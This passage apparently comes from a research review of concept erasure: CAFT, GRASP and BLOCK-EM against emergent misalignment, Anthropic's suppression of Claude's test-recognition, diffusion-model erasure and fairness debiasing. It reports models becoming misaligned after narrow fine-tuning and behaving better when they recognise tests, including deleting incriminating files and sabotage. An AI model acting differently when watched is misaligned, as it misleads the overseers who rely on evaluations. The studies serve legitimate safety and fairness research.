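2. Find the main directions of change, either by principal component analysis or with a sparse autoencoder. A person or another model reads the texts on which each direction is strongest and picks out the unwanted ones.
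3. Fine-tune the original model with those directions removed from its representations at chosen layers.
4. Switch the removal off before anyone uses the model.

The third step computes h ← h − QQᵀh, where h is the representation and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted concept. Weights that act only on these directions receive zero input during training, so their gradient is also zero. CAFT therefore leaves the model's concept of, say, a malicious author in place and is meant only to stop fine-tuning from building on it.

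Removing a concept during training can shift weight onto a proxy, as with the hiring model retrained without gender. Suppose every training example has a "malicious author" input of 1, a "deceptive tone" input of 0.5 and a "code" input of 1, and a linear model must learn to output 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives the inputs weights of 0.44, 0.22 and 0.44. On a question that has the first two inputs but no code, the output is 0.56. If the engineer removes "malicious author" during training, the weights on "deceptive tone" and "code" rise to 0.4 and 0.8, and the output on that question falls to 0.2. It reaches 0 only if the engineer removes "deceptive tone" too.

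### Results on insecure code

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare published CAFT results with results from their own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The first column of the table is the share of answers to general questions that are misaligned, excluding incoherent answers. The second is the share of code completions that contain a vulnerability. A vulnerability counts as success here because writing vulnerable code was the narrow skill in the training data.

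| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with principal components prevented seven eighths of the misaligned answers. The original model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time, and this version of CAFT kept about 83% of the increase that ordinary fine-tuning produced. CAFT with sparse autoencoders kept slightly more of that increase but prevented only two fifths of the misaligned answers.

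GRASP and the other gradient projection subtract the unwanted direction from each weight update and leave the representations unchanged. The model can still use what the direction represents, but training can't strengthen the direction's connection to the task. GRASP takes its direction from the largest component of the weight change in an ordinary fine-tune, so it needs no labels. The labelled version worked after one pass through the data, but misalignment had largely returned after the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the return to the model learning new directions for the same persona, though they did not trace those directions.

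They also tried removing GRASP's directions from the representations, as CAFT would. On a small model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, this cut misalignment from 2.7% to 1.3% without harming the narrow skill. On a model trained on mostly right-leaning financial Reddit posts, the removal had little effect. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and the removal lowered it only to 0.459, compared with 0.397 for GRASP.

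### Comparisons with other methods

Methods are difficult to judge when the training data is bad advice or insecure code, because the skill the model should keep is itself a kind of misbehaviour. Riché and colleagues point out that a method will look good in such a test if it only limits how far anything the model learns spreads. So they paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one and required only the wanted trait to spread. In one of their nine setups, the training data gave dangerous advice, in French, about extreme sports, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

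Riché and colleagues found that CAFT had a worse trade-off, on average, than their own method, which attaches a frozen add-on during training and then discards it. The add-on already produces the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. Ghili and colleagues keep the sensitive attribute during training for a similar reason. The ranking of CAFT and the add-on method is uncertain because results varied widely between setups. Riché and colleagues also took CAFT's directions from the add-on instead of from an ordinary fine-tune, which made the comparison more equal but departed from the original CAFT method.

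Stopping training early is a simpler alternative. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average before emergent misalignment appeared.

 The paper credits CAFT with a better trade-off than early stopping, but notes that someone has to interpret each new model's directions first.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) also had success in medicine by blocking sparse autoencoder features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text. Blocking features linked to artefacts in the records improved the model's predictions. Blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse, so the gain did not come simply from having fewer features.

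### Did the edit remove misalignment or the ability to misbehave?

Nadaf ran a similar experiment with stronger controls on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, he removed the directions in which the two readings differed. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, and coherence improved. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%.

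The random control shows that removing a few random directions is not enough. However, the control did not match the real edit in how much of the model's activity lay in the removed directions. The directions removed in the real edit also overlapped with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, so the edit might have worked by disturbing that character. Nadaf tested this by excluding the overlap, and misalignment still fell to 0.0%.

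The model also lost the narrow skill it was trained on, as its score for giving bad advice dropped from 0.902 to 0.000. The edit may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, rather than misalignment alone, and Nadaf did not run the measurement that would distinguish the two. A harmless fine-tune kept its full score under the same edit, but that score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it is not independent evidence.

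The timing of the removal also mattered. When Nadaf removed the directions from an already fine-tuned model as it generated answers, misalignment fell by only 36%. He also edited a fine-tuned model's weights to clear the directions, then added the persona back in increasing doses. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the persona signal had re-formed inside the cleared subspace.

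Subtracting Nadaf's directions from the weight updates had no effect (26.6% misaligned, against 26.7% without the subtraction), although GRASP edits weight updates successfully. The choice of directions may explain the difference, since GRASP uses the weight change from an actual fine-tune, while Nadaf reused directions from the representations.

### Misalignment that returns by another route

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what a surviving route does. The method leaves features in place and penalises training for strengthening them. The researchers selected 20 features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of which could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. The penalty applies only when a feature moves past its original level in the harmful direction.

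Penalising features chosen from a model trained on bad financial advice reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Penalising random features did not work.

With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu first tested whether changes in later layers were responsible, but misalignment also returned when they froze those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the representation at the penalised layer with the original model's, so the signal was already present at that layer. They searched again and found other features there that could control the behaviour. Penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower during another long run.

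*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's representations, shifting them along directions that reveal what the training was about. Removing five of these directions at the middle layer during training reduced the traces only modestly, and substantial traces remained in every model.

### When one trait changes another

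An edit can also have unintended effects on safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a method that adds a direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination (making things up) and added the "hallucination" direction at increasing strengths.

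At the highest edit strength, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet the models still hallucinated at a rate of 70% or more, so the edit changed refusals more than hallucination, its target. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. With a "sycophancy" direction, the success rate of harmful requests to the Llama model rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, and the study had no random-direction control, so it does not show that the named directions caused these changes.

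### Suppressing "this is a test"

Developers often test models in invented scenarios where the model could misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. If a model behaves better because it recognises the scenario as a test, the results overstate its safety. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a 2025 attempt to measure this effect by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognition.

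Anthropic's researchers chose 14 directions. Four were sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on misalignment tests during training, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Six were features found through less systematic searches, for example among those active when the model mentioned being tested. The last four were differences between paired prompts, such as one that presented a fictional scenario and one that presented a real one.

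The researchers then subtracted a fixed amount of one direction at every token. Unlike ablation, which removes only what is there, this can push a representation past neutral. If a score of 2 meant "test" and −2 meant "real", subtracting 6 from a score of 2 would give −4, which is further towards "real" than an ordinary conversation's score.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unedited | Misaligned, unedited | Misaligned, suppressed | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
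|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not stated |

In the invented scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions either didn't rise or rose only to between 1% and 5%. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to suppression, and with some directions it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. In longer simulated conversations, suppression also increased concerning behaviour, mostly compliance with harmful instructions.

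Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It found no evidence of strategic deception and suspected instead that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles.

### What the random features rule out

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features as strongly as the chosen ones. Mentions of a test fell less than with the chosen features, and the model took no misaligned actions. A disturbance of that size is therefore not enough to cause misbehaviour. The control is less suited to the four paired-prompt directions, because Anthropic did not standardise their size.

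Comparison with random features also can't rule out damage to a related concept. The "fake or suspicious content" feature promotes words such as "fraud", so suppressing it might make a model less alert to wrongdoing, whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic considered a similar explanation, that its directions mix recognition of tests with ethics, and thought it unlikely because the paired prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour. This reasoning is stronger for the directions from the paired prompts than for this feature. In the simulated conversations, though, the fictional-versus-real pair also increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

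Suppression may also have weakened the model's reasoning. The researchers tuned the suppression strength to produce large effects and excluded garbled transcripts, but subtler damage could remain. Anthropic accepts that impaired reasoning could explain one example in which the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision.

There is also some evidence from unedited behaviour, which suppression can't have damaged. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version, the activity of the first four features predicted which responses would be misaligned, even among those that did not mention a test, but it explained only a small part of the variation.

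### If the model still recognises the test

If cues that a scenario is a test survived suppression, the model would look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If suppression makes it take only 40% of test scenarios to be real, researchers will observe misbehaviour in 4% of them. But if suppression also damaged the model's ethics or reasoning, the observed rate would rise, so it could be higher or lower than the rate of misbehaviour in real use.

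The same uncertainty applies when a test finds no misbehaviour. Anthropic took the absence of misbehaviour in the financial crime scenarios as a positive sign. It could mean that the model behaves well there whether or not it recognises a test, or that it still recognised the scenarios by other cues. A drop in mentions of a test doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

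Results from a later model suggest that this happens. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's suppression made that model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them, at least by some measures. With suppression, misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions rose modestly. Anthropic noted that recognising a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also help in real conversations. When Anthropic suppressed three paired-prompt directions in Claude Opus 4.7, deception and important omissions rose slightly more than in previous models, though Anthropic still called the effect modest.

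In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentioned tests much more often than its predecessors. The effects on behaviour were again modest. Suppressing a few named directions is less likely to hide that distinction if the model represents it more widely.

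## Do concepts erased from image generators stay erased?

People can test deletion more directly in an image generator than in a language model, because they can see whether the concept is in the pictures. After erasure, the concept usually doesn't appear when the prompt names it, but it often does when the prompt describes it another way. Erasure also tends to damage pictures of other things.

Most of the experiments use diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. As *TRACE* (2025) explains, such a model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which cross-attention layers use at each step to steer the picture towards what the prompt describes.

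### Changing the weights or editing the activations

Engineers can erase a concept by changing the model's weights. One method, UCE, uses a formula to compute new cross-attention weights that replace the concept with another one. Another, ESD, fine-tunes the model to avoid the concept when the prompt names it. Most methods map the erased concept to a fixed substitute, such as a neutral concept or an empty prompt. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that choosing a different substitute for each erased concept does less damage to other concepts.

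The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and edit the activations, the model's internal representations, while it generates a picture. This edit is easy to undo, because anyone who can run the model without it gets the original model.

The test for both approaches differs from the one in earlier sections, where an eraser succeeded if a probe could not predict the concept from a representation. Here the model must draw something else in place of the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) that a model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters. A picture of something else therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the concept, because the model may only have learned to avoid drawing it.

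Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the erased concept in at most 4.4% of the pictures. When the researchers searched for inputs that would bring the concept back, it appeared in 71.2% of pictures after UCE but only 0.6% after gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. Gradient ascent also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.2% of pictures, compared with 75.0% after UCE.

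### Wooden birds and blue chairs

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, measured the damage on a larger scale. They combined each of 79 everyday objects with every combination of size, colour and material, such as "small red wooden car". Each attribute had three values and could also be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, or 5,056 in all. They generated four pictures per prompt and used an image classifier and three question-answering models to check what was in them.

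One test used prompts that paired the erased object, described with an attribute, with a second object that the model should still draw. After "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage. It is collateral damage, and does not mean that someone can recover the erased concept. The table gives the classifier's results for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

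| | Erased concept still drawn | Other concepts still drawn | Attribute on the preserved object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

The attribute moved in more than half of cases with every method. The original model also made this mistake about a third of the time, so erasure added 17 to 26 percentage points. A likely reason is that the edit removes the bench but leaves the word "wooden" in the prompt. Maps of the model's attention showed that "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird.

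The figures in the first column are much higher than those of Lu and colleagues for ordinary prompts because the column includes prompts that combine the erased object with attributes. In one example, every method stopped the model from drawing "a bird" but not "a red bird". Among the concepts that should have survived, those closest to the erased one were damaged most. For example, no edited model could draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased.

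Erasing a broad category hardly worked. When the researchers erased "vehicle" and then asked for cars, bicycles and other examples, the classifier still found a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the pictures, compared with 96% before the erasure. The figure stayed above 80% for every method in seven of the eleven categories. The word "car" implies a vehicle just as "actress" implies "female", so deleting the broader label leaves the narrower ones in place. Erasing an object's variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once.

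### A lower bound on the damage

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* argues that some of this damage is unavoidable. The argument concerns the activations in one cross-attention layer. All the prompts that produce a horse occupy some region of this space, and the entanglement coefficient κ is the share of that region that other concepts also occupy. The bound is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model draws the erased concept, and γ is the average distance the edit moves the activations for other concepts. L is a constant such that if an activation moves by a distance d, the chance that a concept appears changes by at most L × d.

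If a prompt always produced a horse and now does so with probability at most ε, the probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. The theorem also assumes that a successful edit moves every activation in the horse region by a minimum distance. If some donkey and pony activations lie in that region, the edit moves them too. With κ = 0.8 and L = 0.004, perfect erasure (ε = 0) requires donkey and pony activations to move by at least 200 units on average. Allowing a horse in up to 25% of pictures lowers this to 150. When κ is above zero, ε and γ cannot both be zero.

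The theorem covers only a strict sense of "perfect preservation", in which the activations for other concepts do not move at all. A model could still draw a good donkey after its activations for donkeys had moved. The proof also requires the edit to affect a share κ of prompts about other concepts, which does not follow from the overlap alone. Donkeys and ponies could fill most of the horse region and still be a tiny fraction of what the model can draw besides horses. The bound is therefore more convincing for close neighbours than for other concepts in general.

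The overlap is also hard to measure. κ is estimated as the share of the concept's activations that lie close to an activation of some neighbouring concept. For "castle", the estimate was 0.77 at step 10 of 50 but 0.27 halfway through generation. The ranking of concepts by κ was much more stable than the values.

### Thirteen methods on the same concepts

The researchers tested the prediction on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" with thirteen methods. Some prompts named the concept, while others described only its usual surroundings, such as a jockey at a racetrack for "horse". The jockey is a proxy concept. The original model drew the target concept for 58.7% of the prompts that didn't name it. The table shows averages for some of the methods. SAeUron's averages cover only the four animals. Neighbour preservation is relative to the original model.

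| | Absent when named | Drawn from surroundings | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the thirteen methods kept the named concept out of more than 90% of pictures while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST, which changes only neurons associated with the concept, came close, keeping the concept out of 94.2% of pictures and preserving 76.4% of the neighbours. These results are consistent with a trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving its neighbours, but they don't rule out a better method. SLD erased far more than SAeUron but preserved neighbours about equally well, so many methods do more damage to neighbours than their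 degree of erasure requires.

The link between overlap and damage to neighbouring concepts is clearest for STEREO, the most aggressive method. It preserved 32.0% of the neighbours of "castle", the least entangled concept, and 1.8% of those of "dog", the most entangled. For "dog", its edits moved neighbours' activations about 3.4 times as far as for "castle", and the estimated overlap was 3.3 times as large. However, the four animals have similar estimates, so this is mostly a comparison of one building with four animals. Across five more concepts and four methods, average neighbour preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as the overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

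In FLUX, a generator with a different design, ESD reduced preservation of neighbouring concepts to between 36% and 41% while leaving unrelated concepts almost intact. The researchers could not measure overlap reliably in FLUX. They tested only objects, so the results may not hold for art styles or people's identities.

### One feature for each object

Sparse autoencoders offer a more selective way to edit activations. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trains them on Stable Diffusion's activations from every step of generation. It selects features that take up a larger share of the total activation in pictures of a concept than in other pictures. About two such features per object were enough for a simple classifier to recognise the object at most steps. To erase a concept, SAeUron multiplies that concept's features by a negative number whenever they are unusually active, which pushes the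 representation away from the concept instead of only switching them off. It also preserves the autoencoders' reconstruction error.

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. The benchmark's score averages how often the erased concept disappears, how often the model still draws other concepts of the same kind correctly, and how well the model preserves concepts of the other kind (styles, when an object is erased). SAeUron scored 97.85% for styles, the best of ten methods. For objects it scored 83.69%, second to SalUn, a fine-tuning method that scored 94.28%.

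An autoencoder may spread an object over several features, so Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, trained theirs with labels that tie each concept to a single feature. This raised the object score to 91.51%, compared with 82.29% in their own run of SAeUron. After they erased nine objects in sequence, those objects were absent from 92.4% of the relevant pictures, compared with 64% for SAeUron, but accuracy on everything the model should have kept was only 60.9%, compared with 48.4%. Similar objects still interfered with each other because the training separates objects from styles but not from other objects.

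The two papers also give different impressions of how well SAeUron resists inputs designed to bring an erased concept back. Cywiński and Deja reported a minimal loss. In the SAEmnesia tests on objects, such inputs cut SAeUron's erasure rate from 83.7% to 34.2%, and SAEmnesia's from 97.6% to 57.5%.

### Good detectors, poor handles

UnlearnCanvas counts an object as erased whenever its classifier no longer recognises it, even if the picture is ruined. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with SAEmnesia, used a vision-language model to check pictures for damage. The model found visible artefacts, such as grey blobs, in 57% of SAeUron's pictures and 50% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% without erasure. The SAEmnesia figure is probably too low, because in a sample of 150 pictures,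 people found artefacts in 90.7% of those from SAEmnesia, while the model found them in 39.5%.

The cause seems to be the negative multiplier. At a typical strength, about 28% of the edited activation values fell outside the range that the diffusion model normally produces. The later layers then received values unlike any they had received in training.

The features were still good at finding the object, so the researchers used them only to locate the patches of the representation that contained it, and replaced those patches with others from the same picture. Artefacts fell to about 16% for both autoencoders. Objects disappeared slightly less often (85.4%, down from 87.2%, for SAeUron and 91.4%, down from 94.7%, for SAEmnesia), but the model preserved styles much better.

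Replacing only the patches where SAeUron's features were active erased the object in 49% of cases. Replacing the adjacent patches as well raised this to 85.4%, which suggests that information about an object spreads beyond the places where its named feature is active. The pictures were cleaner, but the erasure was not more thorough. Against inputs designed to bring the object back, the erasure rate fell to 28.3% with SAeUron's features and 56.2% with SAEmnesia's, no better than with the original edits.

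### When the edited layer passes and the picture fails

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, edited autoencoder features in one block of SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, to remove an object from its pictures. Using a linear probe on the edited layer, he looked for the weakest edit after which the probe detected the object in at most 5% of the patches where it had before. The object still appeared in about a third of the finished pictures.

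Results varied widely around the average. Frogs and waterfalls disappeared from every picture, while birds remained in nearly all of them. For birds, switching off the chosen features was already enough to pass the probe's test.

Baker notes that later blocks and the text input can restore a concept after the edited block. The prompt still contains the word "birds", and every later cross-attention layer receives it. He did not test how much each route contributes. The edited block may also have kept the object in a form that the probe missed, since the probe was linear and he trained it before the edit. Choosing the edit strength by looking at generated pictures raised the share of pictures without the object from 67.6% to 82.7%.

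### What an edited model can still draw

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, examined models that had passed the picture test. They used an autoencoder to extract a compact signal for the erased concept from the original model, fed that signal into the edited model and checked whether the concept returned. As a control, they used a signal of the same size built from random features. They counted the concept as recovered only if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the control.

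The study covered six erasure methods and thirteen concepts, which gave 67 combinations suitable for testing. The erased concept returned in 40 of them: 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles, characters or logos.

Shi and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. They tried two rules for choosing where to supply the signal, which succeeded in 22 and 37 combinations, and counted a combination if either rule worked. They had also used some test results to choose their design. In a new test on cats after erasure with UCE, with the procedure fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for the control. This was below their threshold for recovery. In a separate sample, human judges found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. The detector sometimes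 responded to cat fur in pictures that had no cat.

A successful recovery can show that the edited model is still able to generate the concept when something other than the prompt supplies it. It does not prove that the edited model kept the information, because the signal came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. Five of the six methods changed only the cross-attention weights, which connect the prompt to the picture, and left the rest of the image-generating network unchanged.

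## Does removing a protected attribute make decisions fairer?

Removing a protected attribute, such as gender or race, often narrows the differences in how a model treats groups, but it doesn't reliably eliminate them and can create new ones. For example, a classifier that never receives gender can still recognise qualified women less often than qualified men. Testing whether a probe can still predict the attribute also doesn't show whether decisions depend on it, as was the case for grammatical properties in BERT.

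### The gender direction in word vectors

Much of the early work on debiasing concerned word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words. Algorithms compute these vectors based on which words occur together in large collections of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. Differences between vectors also capture relationships. For example, "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman".

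Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that word vectors trained on Google News articles captured gender stereotypes, including the one in the title. They computed the difference between the vectors in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and took the main direction of these differences as the gender direction g. They then subtracted the part along g from the vector of every word that is gender-neutral by definition, such as "nurse", and rescaled the result to length 1. Finally, they adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both. A majority of crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of word similarity barely changed.

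Bolukbasi and colleagues also described indirect bias. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", largely because "receptionist" and "softball" both had female associations. After the edit, "receptionist" ranked lower among the occupations closest to "softball", but the researchers could not measure indirect bias overall.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that much of the gender information remained. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" before the edit and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", leaving out words such as "mother", and clustered their edited vectors into two groups without using labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table shows how often the clusters and the classifier matched a word's original leaning. The second method, GN-GloVe, concentrates gender in one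 number during training so that users can discard that number.

| | Clusters, before | Clusters, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the gender direction | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The edit changes how close "nurse" is to "she" but hardly changes how close it is to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which act as proxies for gender. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could learn to prefer some stereotypically male words and extend that preference to other such words, although they did not test a classifier of this kind.

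Caring professions would be close together even if their vectors contained nothing about gender, so the clusters alone do not prove that a decision would be unfair. Ravfogel and colleagues make a similar point about "chemist", whose neighbours are other sciences that originally leaned male. Their method, INLP, reduced a measure of overlap between clusters and gender from 100% to 0.3%, but the correlation between a profession's original leaning and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

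### Attributes recovered after adversarial training

Adversarial removal trains a representation to make a probe fail, so the probe's failure may not show that the attribute is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The data were balanced, so guessing the race, gender or age group of a tweet's author would be right half the time. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and words, so they partly reflect dialect.

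During training, the probe's accuracy fell to around 50%. The researchers then trained a new probe with the same design on the same tweets.

| | New probe after ordinary training | New probe after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment task | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, mention task | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, mention task | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, mention task | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the new probe's advantage over guessing for race in the sentiment task, but only 16% for gender. It worked mostly against the probe used during training. On tweets that neither network had seen, the new probe did even better, correctly identifying race 59.7% of the time in the sentiment task.

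### Biographies without "he" and "she"

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested decisions directly. They created the collection of biographies that many of the erasure studies use, and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from a list of 28. They then deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr" from the biographies and retrained the classifiers.

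After the deletion, the remaining text still contained plenty of information about gender. In a sample balanced by gender and occupation, new classifiers predicted gender from that text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were the most informative, and a neural network trained without pronouns gave "women" more weight when it predicted occupations.

The deletion made decisions somewhat fairer, with almost no loss of accuracy. For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the gap between the share of women and the share of men whose occupation the classifier identified correctly. These gaps narrowed, but some remained large, and they still followed the existing gender balance of each occupation. Across three kinds of classifier, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74.

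A gap in recognition rates between men and women can make an existing imbalance worse. When the text still included pronouns, one classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it recognised. If a second classifier with the same rates filtered that group, the women's share would fall to 9.2%.

Ravfogel and colleagues left the pronouns in the biographies and applied INLP to the representations. With BERT, the typical gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They retrained the final classifier after the edit. With the same retraining, LEACE narrowed the gap much less. INLP may have narrowed it more because it fits each probe within a single occupation and deletes far more directions,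 which would also explain its larger loss of accuracy.

Removing the attribute reduced accuracy more when the attribute was more strongly associated with the label. In a test on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English. At 50%, INLP reduced the gap in recognising sentiment from 0.19 to 0.16, and accuracy fell by one point. At 80%, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. They caution that hiding an attribute from a classifier does not in general satisfy standard definitions of fairness, though the two are often correlated.

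### Balanced photographs that still give gender away

Balancing the training data is an alternative to deleting the attribute. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this on networks that recognise objects (in the COCO dataset) or actions (in imSitu) in photographs of people. They removed photographs until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women.

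The researchers measured how accurately an attacker could guess gender from a network's outputs. Some of that accuracy is unavoidable, because even the correct labels reveal gender if, for instance, plates appear more often with women. For comparison, they added random errors to the correct labels until these were as inaccurate as the network's outputs, then measured how accurately an attacker could guess gender from them. They call the difference between the two accuracies bias amplification. The table gives it in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded accuracies.

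| | Gender from correct labels | Gender from labels with random errors | Gender from network outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing made the labels almost uninformative about gender but did not reduce the amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks used unlabelled features of the photographs. For example, if children often appear in photographs of cooking, a network may associate the two. If children also appear more often with women than with men, the network will then predict cooking too often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training data.

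Part of the measured amplification may arise because the attacker received the network's outputs as unbounded scores but the labels as zeros and ones. Scores can hold more information, as they do in concept bottleneck models. The network's actual decisions may therefore reveal less about gender than these figures suggest.

Adversarial removal from a late layer reduced amplification to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu, and lowered F1 by only 1.2 and 2.3 points respectively. Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker on the outputs, so this result does not depend on the probe used in training having failed. Blacking out the people in COCO left more amplification, 5.3 points, and lowered F1 by 11.9 points because it also hid objects.

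### Race in medical images

A model may infer an attribute from a cue that people can't find, unlike pronouns in a biography. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks could predict patients' recorded race from medical images, although clinicians could not identify what the networks were using. A later review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, gives an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 for such predictions.

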